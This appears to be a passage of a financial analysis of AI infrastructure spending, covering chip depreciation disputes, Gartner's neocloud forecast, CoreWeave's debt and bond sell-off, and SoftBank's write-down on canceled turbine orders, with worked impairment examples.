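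Burry's argument starts from Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. According to the newsletter The Dig, he claims that the equipment's real economic life is also closer to two or three years than to five or six. Gartner's public argument does not include this claim, and the revenue shortfall it describes would exist even if every depreciation schedule were accurate.

Burry's argument is weak where it infers a chip's economic life from the product cycle. A new chip reduces what the old one can earn, but the old one still works and customers can still rent it. In late 2026, H100s that went into service in 2023 rented for more than they had a year earlier, though by Burry's reasoning they should have been at or past the end of their lives.

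The companies announced these changes themselves, so "fraud" is also hard to justify. Amazon and Meta published the dollar effect on their profits, and an investor who disliked the new schedule could remove that effect from the figures. But outsiders can't check whether the estimate is reasonable for AI chips in particular, because the accounts mix them with other servers. Elder notes that Alphabet and its peers give very little information about their depreciation.

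However, the amount at issue has grown since Burry's post. On the illustrative spending path used earlier, equipment would have a carrying amount of $4.5 trillion at the end of 2030 with a six-year life, and $2.6 trillion with a three-year life. If Burry is right about the chips and their owners keep six-year schedules, about $1.9 trillion of cost that should already have been expensed would still be on the books. That is over half of Gartner's $3.5 trillion exposure. The comparison overstates the effect because it treats all the spending as chips and servers, but even half of the $1.9 trillion would be more than five times the $176 billion that made headlines.

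### The replies to Burry

In response, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that A100s, the generation before the H100, were still running at full utilization about six years after Nvidia had shipped them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at a conference on November 18, 2026, that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, Rajgopal reports. Both companies have an interest in long chip lives, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft depreciates them.

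They are probably right that the chips remain useful, but utilization doesn't measure price. The H100 in the earlier example was fully rented at 70 cents an hour and still lost almost 80% of its carrying amount. Rajgopal makes the same objection and adds that buying a chip can be a bad investment even if the company depreciates it sensibly.

Cooper's more technical defense is that a company planning to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation. If it expects to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000, it depreciates $24,000 over three years, or $8,000 a year. A company that keeps the same chip for six years, until it is worthless, depreciates $6,667 a year. The first company's yearly charge is only a fifth higher, even though it keeps the chip for half as long. This works only if there are buyers for used chips in three years, which is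 far from certain if everyone is selling.

Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to estimate useful lives realistically, because if they assume too long a life, they eventually have to report higher depreciation or a loss on early retirement, as Amazon did. That is true, but while spending is growing, those charges can be years away, and the managers who chose the schedule may have left by then.

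Cooper himself criticizes the accounting rules. US rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, while international rules do when a part is a significant share of the cost. For example, a $100,000 system might have $70,000 of chips that last four years and $30,000 of racks and power equipment that last ten. Depreciating them separately gives a charge of $20,500 a year for the first four years. Using a single six-year life for the whole system reduces the charge to $16,667 a year. After four years, when the chips are no longer useful, the system's book value is $15,333 higher than it would be with separate schedules. This can happen without any dishonesty, since six years could be a fair average for the whole system.

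The other problem is how companies apply a change in useful life. They spread the remaining carrying amount over the new remaining life and don't restate past years. Suppose a company depreciates a $60,000 server over four years, at $15,000 a year, and after two years extends the life to six. It then spreads the remaining $30,000 over four years, at $7,500 a year, which is less than the $10,000 a year it would have charged with a six-year life from the start. For the next two years, its reported profits are higher than under either schedule used consistently. In the two years after that, they are still higher than under a consistent six-year schedule, but lower than under the four-year one, which would have no cost left to charge. Some of the benefit Amazon and Meta reported came from this effect, because their changes applied to servers they already owned.

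Rajgopal suggests comparing a chip's carrying amount with the cost of buying the same computing power today. If a $60,000 B200 does the work of 3.5 H100s, one H100's worth of computing costs about $17,000 new. The three-year-old H100 in the earlier example is carried at $20,000, which is too high by this measure, even though at current rents the chip would bring in nearly three times that amount in its last three years. Rajgopal cautions that such comparisons are rough, because newer chips may need new buildings, power and cooling.

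The purchase price also matters, though neither side of the dispute gives it much attention. Most H100 owners bought their chips before server prices jumped in 2026, then rented them out during a shortage. Companies that bought during the shortage have more to recover and no assurance that rents will stay high. If a B200 and its share of the server cost $60,000, renting it out at $9.52 an hour would recover the price in under a year, while the $2.40 that full competition might bring would take almost four years.

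## CoreWeave and the forecast for rented AI computing

Neoclouds depend on rental prices more than other chip owners do, because renting out chips is nearly their whole business. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of them will "cease independent operations" by 2030. As EconoTimes points out, this does not mean that they will all close. A neocloud that sells itself to a larger rival counts toward the 80%, even if it gets a good price and its data centers keep running. ServerNews' *Gartner* (2026), a Russian article based on The Register's coverage, also reports that competitors would absorb some of the neoclouds, although its headline describes 80% of them as evaporating.

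The 80% is a share of companies, not chips. If ten large neoclouds owned most of the equipment and ninety small ones owned the rest, the small ones could make up the entire 80%. CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, could therefore do well even if Gartner is right.

### Why Gartner expects a shake-out

In the release that Gibson reprinted, Gartner blames cost pressure and the lack of a business model that sets neoclouds apart. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* makes a similar argument. Neoclouds began by meeting demand during a chip shortage, and McKinsey considers the economics of renting out bare machines fragile. To last, neoclouds have to add AI services, which puts them in direct competition with hyperscalers. McKinsey sees better prospects in niches such as sovereign computing, where a customer's data and operations stay within one country.

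Gartner sounded much more positive in June, when it predicted that neoclouds would capture 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion (Gartner, 2026). Its analyst Enrique Castera said neoclouds stood out for better performance on AI work, flexible terms and often lower prices, and Gartner advised technology managers to consider using them. Both forecasts can be right if a few survivors take the whole 20%. But according to the October forecast, a manager who picked a neocloud at random would have less than a one in five chance of choosing one that stays independent.

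### What Gartner counts as rented AI computing

Gartner also expects the rental market to grow too slowly. It forecasts that spending on AI-optimized IaaS will rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. Steady growth between those figures would be about 38% a year, giving $91 billion in 2028 and $126 billion in 2029. Spending over the four years would then total about $460 billion. Gartner expects AI providers to spend $6 trillion on infrastructure over the same period, about 13 times as much.

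That comparison is not like for like. Gartner (2025) defines the market as spending on high-performance computing resources, such as AI chips, designed for large-scale AI processing. The forecast covers spending by end users and does not separate neoclouds from hyperscalers. In August, Gartner (2026) put the market at $42.3 billion for 2026, about 15% of all spending on rented infrastructure.

These figures are too small to include all the computing power that AI developers rent. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, nearly as much as the whole market from 2027 to 2030. Even without its $161 billion of chip leases, Anthropic's commitments equal more than 60% of that market. Gartner might doubt that Anthropic will be able to pay, but that would not explain the 2026 figure, because Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of that year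 was already at least $17 billion.

The likely explanation is the phrase "end-user". If Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and uses them to serve its own customers, Microsoft is not the end user. Gartner may treat AI developers the same way, though this isn't clear from its public text.

Will Sommer's claim that most providers will not recover their investment in time is therefore weaker than it looks, because it is based on the growth of this market, which seems to exclude many of the neoclouds' largest contracts. The forecast is more useful as a rough measure of the demand neoclouds could fall back on if those customers left. In 2030 they would be competing with hyperscalers for $174 billion. A 20% share, taken from the June forecast, would give neoclouds about $35 billion in total. CoreWeave alone expects to end 2026 with revenue at an annual rate of $18.5 billion to $19.5 billion, according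 to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*.

### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

Deutscher (2026) writes in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* that CoreWeave has grown from three data centers to 51 in four years, mostly on borrowed money. The company has to buy chips before it earns anything from them. Nitin Agrawal, its finance chief, told analysts in August that it pays for a new cluster with debt, customers' prepayments and its own capital. Customers start paying rent once the cluster is delivered. According to Constellation Research's summary of the plan, the rent first pays off the debt on the equipment, and CoreWeave keeps the rent after that.

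Some of the loans are backed by the computing equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan of this kind that it can draw in stages. It also raised more than $10 billion from unsecured debt and from convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Holders of unsecured debt have no claim on particular chips, so their repayment depends on the company's overall finances.

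The June 30 balance sheet that CoreWeave (2026) published in August shows $35.1 billion of debt. Lenders on about 90% of that debt can pursue CoreWeave's other property if the equipment doesn't cover what they are owed. The company also had $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities. Its property and equipment had a carrying amount of $46.7 billion.

Shareholders' equity was only $5.0 billion, so an 11% write-down of the property and equipment would have eliminated it, before any tax effect. CoreWeave's accounts for the first half of 2026 list no separate impairment charge.

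CoreWeave's revenue is growing very fast, but so is its interest expense. The third-quarter figures below come from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The first-quarter figures are CoreWeave's half-year totals minus its second-quarter figures.

| CoreWeave in 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Interest ($ billion) | Net loss ($ billion) |
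|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.08 | -0.14 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Second quarter | 2.58 | -0.05 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Third quarter | 3.66 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

CoreWeave now makes an operating profit, but in the third quarter that profit covered only about a quarter of the interest on its debt. The debt rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46.9 billion at the end of September.

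### A few very large customers

CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue was about $104 billion in June and $132.5 billion in September. Much of the June figure came from deals with Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to Deutscher. The newsletter longyield puts Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue at about 67%.

*Wiki/Primary documents* quotes CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 on two of the contracts. One commits OpenAI to pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, and the other initially committed Meta to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031. Because the contracts are so long, CoreWeave expects to keep depending on a small number of customers.

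These customers differ a lot in how reliably they can pay. Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses. OpenAI, like the other developers behind the cloud industry's backlog, depends much more on AI revenue growth and on its investors.

### The sell-off of October 2026

In August, CoreWeave reported that it had used almost $6 billion more cash than it generated in the second quarter. Its shares rose 19% because the results also showed strong demand, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026). Two months later, investors were worrying about the borrowing that covered this cash shortfall.

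On Tuesday, October 13, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on a $1.25 billion batch of CoreWeave bonds had briefly passed 15%. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Elon Musk replied "Yikes" to the post. On Wednesday, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%. Shares of DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, which have similar businesses, each fell more than 10%, and Oracle's fell 8.8%.

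BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reported that the yield on the company's bonds due in 2031 had passed 16% by Thursday. The yearly cost of insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default had risen to about $10. The article translates this into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. That figure depends on how much lenders would recover after a default. With the common assumption of 40%, the chance is about 57%. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, so both figures probably overstate the chance of default they expect.

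Gartner's warning, published that Wednesday, may have added to the gloom, but it didn't start the sell-off. The bonds were already falling on Tuesday, and semiconductor shares had been falling for days. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) found the immediate cause of Wednesday's selling hard to identify. They point to rising interest rates and several delayed share listings, including one by the Australian data center operator Firmus. Unexpectedly high inflation figures that morning had briefly pushed the yield on 10-year US government bonds above 5.30%. Neither they nor Deutscher mentions Gartner.

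The sell-off is also poor evidence for the revenue shortfall Gartner describes, because CoreWeave was not short of customers. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that rents for its newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. CoreWeave had also raised prices by 25% in July. Investors instead doubted that it could keep borrowing at a cost it could afford.

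### Whether the backlog covers the debt

In a memo to employees on the day of the fall, Intrator responded that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally" and that the backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

This is right in a narrow sense. In the second quarter, CoreWeave kept 59 cents of each dollar of revenue before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay. At that margin, the September backlog would leave about $78 billion before those costs, well above the $46.9 billion of debt.

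However, CoreWeave can't earn the whole backlog with the equipment it has running. At the third-quarter rate, fulfilling $132.5 billion of contracts would take nine years, while the OpenAI and Meta contracts end in about five. Five years at that rate would bring in $73 billion of revenue, which at the same margin would leave about $43 billion, slightly less than the debt before any interest. The comparison is a little unfair to CoreWeave, because some of the debt paid for equipment that had not yet started earning. Still, the backlog supports the debt only if CoreWeave finishes a lot more capacity, which takes more money.

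Some of the backlog will bring in no new cash, because customers had already paid CoreWeave $9.7 billion by June for computing power it had not yet supplied, and backlog figures normally include such work. CoreWeave also defines its backlog as subject to delivery and availability requirements, so a late data center can delay revenue while the company still owes interest on its debt.

### What has happened since

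CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in October, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). They rose in late trading on November 10, when the company reported its third-quarter results. It raised its 2026 revenue forecast to between $13.0 billion and $13.3 billion and now plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion.

The high yields raised the cost of new borrowing, but not the interest on bonds CoreWeave had already sold at a fixed rate. Agrawal told analysts that at current yields the parent company does not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027. CoreWeave instead expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

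CoreWeave is also preparing a loan tied to customer contracts, which it expects to be rated investment grade, meaning fairly safe. Dina reports that early talks suggest a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half of what CoreWeave's riskier bonds pay. Evidently, lenders trust some of its customers far more than they trust CoreWeave. But the loan puts holders of its existing unsecured bonds at a disadvantage, because money from the best contracts will go to the new lenders first.

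Intrator expects most of the money for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). This reduces the need for expensive bonds, but a prepayment is money that CoreWeave won't receive later. If Nvidia helps pay for the chips it sells, it also takes on some of the risk that they won't earn enough.

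The November results therefore eased the immediate worry about funding, but CoreWeave remained dependent on outside money. One analyst Dina quotes still called it "a structurally challenged business".

### From a lost customer to a write-down

A hypothetical neocloud shows how this kind of business could end up with an impairment. It buys a cluster for $6.0 billion and depreciates it evenly over six years, the same useful life CoreWeave uses. One customer signs a four-year contract that brings in $1.9 billion a year after running costs. When the contract ends, the neocloud has to rent out the cluster at market prices, which fall as newer chips arrive.

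| Year | Carrying amount at year end ($ billion) | Net cash if the customer pays ($ billion) | Net cash if the customer fails after year 2 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After two years, the neocloud expects to receive another $5.0 billion if the customer keeps paying. That exceeds the cluster's carrying amount of $4.0 billion, so the cluster passes the US impairment test.

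If the customer goes bankrupt and the neocloud finds new customers only at the lower market rent, it expects $2.9 billion and the cluster fails the test. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $2.26 billion, so the write-down is $1.74 billion, even though every chip is still rented out.

The debt makes things worse. Suppose the neocloud borrowed $5.0 billion at 10% and agreed to repay the principal in four equal yearly installments, so that revenue from the contract would pay off the loan. When the customer fails, the neocloud still owes $2.5 billion. In the third year it has to pay $1.5 billion in principal and interest, but the cluster brings in only $0.9 billion.

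The neocloud could ask to spread the remaining debt over four years. At 10% interest, the cluster would still earn about $0.2 billion less than it needs to repay the debt. At 16%, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, the shortfall would be $0.6 billion. If a loan gives the lender a claim on the whole company, CoreWeave would have to cover such a shortfall from its other business.

The US test leaves interest out, so higher interest does not itself cause the impairment, but it can enlarge the write-down indirectly. If buyers also face higher borrowing costs and want a 16% return, they will pay only $2.1 billion for the cluster, and the write-down grows to $1.9 billion. A neocloud that runs out of cash may also have to sell equipment it would rather keep, and then has to count the sale price instead of the later rent.

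Even if the customer pays in full, the neocloud may have to take a write-down when the contract ends. The cluster's carrying amount is then $2.0 billion, but it can earn only another $1.2 billion, so it fails the impairment test. Discounting those remaining earnings at 12% gives a write-down of $0.98 billion. The investment was still a good one, because the cluster brings in $8.8 billion over its life, $2.8 billion more than it cost, for an annual return of about 15% before tax.

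The write-down in that case reflects the depreciation schedule more than the investment, because the contract brought in most of the cash early while the neocloud spread the cost evenly. Neither a write-down at a neocloud nor the absence of one is therefore enough to show whether Gartner was right about returns.

CoreWeave's share price may have fallen sharply enough in October to require an impairment test. The company's equipment would probably pass for now, because its contracts still have years of payments left.

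### What long contracts protect against

A long fixed-price contract protects a neocloud against falling rents while it lasts. If the contract is "take-or-pay", the customer also has to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Futu News, summarizing CoreWeave's November 2025 earnings call, says such contracts make the company's cash flow predictable. This protection is the main reason a glut of chips in 2028 might not hurt CoreWeave much until the 2030s.

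But like the rest of the cloud industry's backlog, the contract's value depends on the customer's ability to pay. The neocloud also doesn't get paid if it delivers late, and the contract doesn't set the rent after it expires.

CoreWeave's leases may outlast its customers' contracts. As of June, only $0.6 billion of its $16.3 billion in operating lease liabilities was due within a year, which suggests that most of the leases run for many years. If a customer leaves in 2031, CoreWeave may still owe rent on the building.

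Fixed prices also prevent the owner from earning more when rents rise. CoreWeave's 25% price increase in July could help only where it was free to set a new price, since customers with older fixed-price contracts kept their existing rates. The neoclouds with the safest income may therefore gain the least from a shortage, which matters for Gartner's forecast.

### Why hyperscalers can wait longer

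Gartner contrasts neoclouds with hyperscalers, whose large and varied revenue "could plausibly sustain AI investments for years". Amazon's cloud business keeps almost 38% of its sales as operating profit, compared with less than 6% at CoreWeave in the third quarter. A hyperscaler can also use chips it can't rent out in its own products, and it may be able to test a weak cluster for impairment together with stronger ones.

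Hyperscalers can pass some of their risk on to neoclouds. Microsoft rents from CoreWeave while building its own data centers, so longyield describes it as both CoreWeave's largest customer and a credible competitor. If demand falls, Microsoft can keep its own chips in use and let its rental contracts expire, leaving CoreWeave with idle data centers.

The distinction between the two groups isn't exact. Oracle has plenty of other business, but it borrowed heavily to build data centers, and its shares fell with CoreWeave's in October. BNN Bloomberg reports that the construction boom is straining cash flow even at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

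Hyperscalers are financially safer than CoreWeave, but they own far more of the assets Gartner considers exposed to write-downs. The big US technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on the build-out this year, according to forecasts cited by BNN Bloomberg, out of Gartner's total of nearly $1 trillion. CoreWeave's $37 billion to $39 billion is about 4% of that total. Even if CoreWeave failed and wrote off everything it owned, the loss would be only a small part of the $3.5 trillion.

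## SoftBank's write-down and unfinished data centers

Data centers can lose money before they have any customers. On November 10, 2026, SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company that owns about 13% of OpenAI, reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on power generation equipment for AI data centers in the US. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), citing SoftBank's filing, reports that $2.85 billion of the loss was advance payments that suppliers will not refund and $0.88 billion was the cost of changing and settling contracts.

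### What SoftBank bought

The buyer, Silver Bands 7, is a subsidiary of SoftBank and its second Vision Fund. It signed contracts to reserve manufacturing capacity and buy equipment for several US projects, and by the end of September it had paid suppliers $9.48 billion.

SoftBank has not published a full list of the suppliers, but press reports agree that the equipment was mainly gas turbines. 凤凰网's *“赌徒”孙正义，弃牌了？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, cites a Financial Times report that SoftBank ordered about 170 turbines from the American manufacturer GE Vernova for about $10 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank reserved more than 13 gigawatts, which exceeds Connecticut's generating capacity.

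Reports disagree on how much of this SoftBank canceled. The Tom's Hardware headline implies all 13 gigawatts, while the Chinese analysis puts the cut at nearly 30% of orders. The lost advances are 30% of the $9.48 billion, so the analysis may be describing the share of money lost rather than the share of turbines canceled. The headline is hard to believe, because SoftBank should have lost far more of what it had paid if it canceled everything, unless most of the payments were refundable.

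Reports also conflict on whether the loss concerns SoftBank's largest project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. The filing lists PORTS-Pike among the projects the contracts were meant to supply. But SoftBank says in its slides that the loss is unrelated to the campus, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a Japanese article based on both documents. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, treats this as backtracking and cites the Financial Times' view that the Ohio project probably caused the loss. Both documents could be right if the contracts covered several sites and SoftBank dropped only equipment for sites other than PORTS-Pike.

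### How SoftBank accounted for it

SoftBank follows international accounting rules and recorded the loss under "other gain/loss". An advance payment is an asset because it gives the buyer a right to future equipment. Once SoftBank gave up that right and could not get a refund, the asset was worth nothing, so SoftBank did not need the cash flow forecasts used to test working equipment for impairment. The $0.88 billion was the cost of leaving or changing contracts. Press reports often call the whole loss a write-down, but only the $2.85 billion closely resembles one.

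SoftBank may recover some of the loss through rebates that suppliers granted it on equipment it buys over the next ten years. The rebates total up to $2.1 billion and are subject to conditions. SoftBank did not record them as an asset because it could not determine their value. If it earned the maximum in equal yearly amounts, the rebates would be worth about $1.2 billion today at a 12% discount rate, or a third of the loss.

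Jiji Press (2026), in *SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept*, reported SoftBank's first April–September loss in three years. Without the equipment loss, the company would have made a pre-tax profit of about ¥158 billion instead of a ¥439 billion loss. Its financing costs for the same six months were ¥791 billion, more than the equipment loss. Reuters suggested that the borrowing might deserve more attention than the lost advances, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损70亿美元，数据中心与融资成本施压* (2026).

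### Weak demand, a change of plan or a bad price?

SoftBank explained the write-down by saying it had revised its purchasing "given the evolving requirements of its existing and planned projects", as quoted in Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). Finance chief Yoshimitsu Goto told reporters that fierce competition for power equipment had led SoftBank to buy before settling its long-term specifications. He added that companies often have to change a strategy that looked fine a year or two earlier.

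The delivery times make this plausible. According to 凤凰网, a data center can start running as little as 18 months after construction begins, but the wait for a large gas turbine now stretches to 2030. A company that wants both ready at the same time has to order the turbines well before it starts building. Nvidia will probably release at least one new chip architecture in that time, so the buyer may be choosing a power plant before anyone has announced the chips it will power.

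Dan Niles, an investment manager, is more pessimistic. He argues that if demand were real, SoftBank could have sold the equipment to someone else instead of taking the loss (Scott, 2026, *SoftBank's $3.7 Billion Write-Down Signals Deeper Pain Ahead For Neocloud Sector*).

Turbines are scarce, so a place in the order queue should be worth a lot. JPMorgan counted a record 38 gigawatts of orders in the second quarter of 2026 and expects about 120 gigawatts for the year, but manufacturers can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year.

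But most of SoftBank's loss was on advance payments, not finished turbines, and the contracts may have barred it from selling its reservation to another buyer. If so, the supplier could keep the advance and sell the same production slot again, which might also explain why suppliers were willing to offer rebates. This is a guess, because the contracts are not public. Even if SoftBank had tried and failed to find a buyer, that would be evidence about demand for those turbines rather than demand for AI computing.

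SoftBank may also have paid too much, though the prices it agreed to are not public. Paying a deposit can be a sound decision even if the company later loses it. Suppose a company pays $300 million to reserve turbines that it has a 50% chance of needing. If it needs them, the reservation lets its data center open a year earlier and earn an extra $1 billion. The expected gain is $500 million, so the reservation is worthwhile even though the company has a 50% chance of losing the deposit. SoftBank's decision was worse if it could have settled its specifications first without losing much time.

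A change of plan is the best-supported explanation, and the rush to reserve equipment made that change expensive. SoftBank is still pursuing US data centers. In March it launched a group to work on power generation and AI infrastructure in Ohio, and SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026) lists GE Vernova among the companies that want to take part. Nvidia has also promised to invest $3 billion in SB Energy, SoftBank's data center developer. However, SoftBank has not said what changed, and "evolving requirements" could include a customer wanting less capacity, so weak demand at a particular site remains possible.

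### How a site loses value before it opens

A delay is expensive because chips lose value while they sit unused. Suppose a company spends $4.0 billion on a data center and its chips, and expects to use them for five years. Rents fall each year as newer chips arrive. The table shows the cash left after running costs, in billions of dollars, if the site opens on time and if it opens a year late because it lacks power.

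| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens on time | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | – | 4.5 |
| Opens a year late | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

Opening late replaces the site's best year with a poor one at the end, which turns a $0.5 billion profit into a $0.5 billion loss. If the company borrowed the whole cost at 10%, it also owes $0.4 billion in interest for the idle year.

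Depreciation normally starts only when an asset is ready for use, so the chips stay on the books at full cost during the delay, even as their earning power falls. When the late site opens, its carrying amount is still $4.0 billion, but it can bring in only $3.5 billion, so it fails the US impairment test. A buyer who wanted a 12% return would pay about $2.7 billion, and the company would have to write off the $1.3 billion difference.

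The damage from leaving chips idle depends on rental prices. An owner whose H100s sat in boxes from October 2025 to October 2026 missed a year of income but could then rent them out at higher prices.

Politics, as well as power, could delay data centers. Gulf Times reports that many winners of the November midterm elections in the US have promised to slow data center projects, in some cases with moratoriums on new construction. A site with land and turbines but no building permit could face a long delay.

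A late site may also lose its tenant. Contracts for computing power often set delivery deadlines, and a customer who can cancel after a missed deadline may do so if rents have fallen, leaving the owner to find another tenant at the lower rent. Customers may also try to leave contracts that the owner has honored. Niles points to the chipmaker Microchip Technology, whose customers signed long-term supply agreements during the shortage after the Covid-19 pandemic. When demand returned to normal, many refused to honor them, and Microchip's revenue was more than 40% below the previous year's level for four quarters in a row.

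If the owner runs out of funding, it may have to sell a site that is still worth finishing. Suppose it has spent $1.0 billion and needs another $3.0 billion to finish a site that would then be worth $3.6 billion. A buyer would pay at most $0.6 billion for the unfinished site, so the owner would lose at least 40% of what it spent. Niles expects this risk to grow for neoclouds, because Nvidia has helped to finance many of them and may become stricter after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

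### Meta's dropped data centers

A new design can make data centers obsolete before they are finished. In 2022, Meta canceled several data center projects as it moved to a new design. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in February 2023 that the design was cheaper to build and could handle both AI and other work.

Meta's annual report for 2022 shows a $1.34 billion charge for the abandoned data center assets, part of a $4.61 billion restructuring that also included layoffs and office closures. In 2023 Meta reversed $224 million of the data center charge, leaving a net cost of about $1.12 billion. Meta reported the charge as restructuring, and as "abandonment" in its cash flow statement. A search for impaired chips would have missed it, as it would have missed Amazon's early retirements of servers.

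Meta did not cancel the projects because of weak demand for AI. Its capital spending dipped from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, then rose to $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. But Meta's revenue had fallen slightly in 2022 and it was cutting costs everywhere, which probably made it easier to cancel projects instead of finishing them to the old design.

The $1.34 billion was about 4% of what Meta invested that year. If all AI providers lost the same share of their 2026 spending to design changes, they would lose roughly $40 billion. That is more than ten times SoftBank's loss, but just over 1% of Gartner's $3.5 trillion.

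Meta could also afford to start again, but a developer with one half-built site and a large loan might have to finish the old design and accept lower rents.

### Stranded chips during a shortage

On October 24, 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that there would be "a lot of stranded compute in partially complete data centers". EconoTimes notes that he gave no project or capacity details and did not mention Gartner's forecast. Musk's company SpaceX rents out computing power, so it competes with the builders of those data centers. A few days before SoftBank's results, Musk claimed that SoftBank was defaulting on its turbine orders. SoftBank replied, "This is simply not correct at all."

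Musk could still be right about stranded chips, even though computing power was scarce in late 2026. Finished data centers can be in short supply while some chips sit unusable. If electricity is the bottleneck, the same delay that leaves chips in boxes at one site lets the owner of a working site charge more.

Turbine orders suggest that power is a serious bottleneck. 凤凰网 reports that the largest AI campuses need more electricity than the public grid can supply, so their developers commonly build gas plants. GE Vernova has contracts for 122 gigawatts of turbines, with deliveries into 2032. Only about 20% of that capacity is explicitly for data centers, so AI developers have to compete with ordinary power companies for most of the production.

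The evidence for idle capacity at working data centers is much weaker. The rise in H100 rents, CoreWeave's July price increase and the premium Anthropic paid for short-term computing power would be hard to explain if many owners had idle machines. Rents for the newer B300 chip fell by 5.7% in a week in late November, but a week of prices for one chip is weak evidence about the whole market.

Prices measure occupancy only indirectly, and they miss any chips not yet on the market because their buildings are unfinished, which are the ones Musk was talking about. The claim that builders had already built too much by late 2026 therefore looks wrong for working data centers and unproven for unfinished ones.

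The shortage is also poor evidence about conditions in 2029, because many of the sites now under construction will open in 2027 or 2028, possibly around the same time. Microchip's customers, too, signed their contracts when chips were scarce.

### Why full data centers can still earn too little

Gartner predicts that data centers will earn too little revenue to justify their cost, not that they will sit empty. The late site in the table could rent out every chip from the day it opens and still lose $0.5 billion.

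Renting out idle machines would not raise nearly enough revenue either. Suppose Gartner based its $3.6 trillion revenue forecast on owners renting out only 80% of their capacity. Renting out the rest at the same price would raise revenue to $4.5 trillion, just over half of the $8.5 trillion that Gartner says they need. But the extra supply would probably push the price down.

Rents are therefore a better test of Gartner's argument than occupancy. The high rents of late 2026 count against the argument because each machine earns more, but they would have to last for years to pay for equipment that companies are only now ordering.
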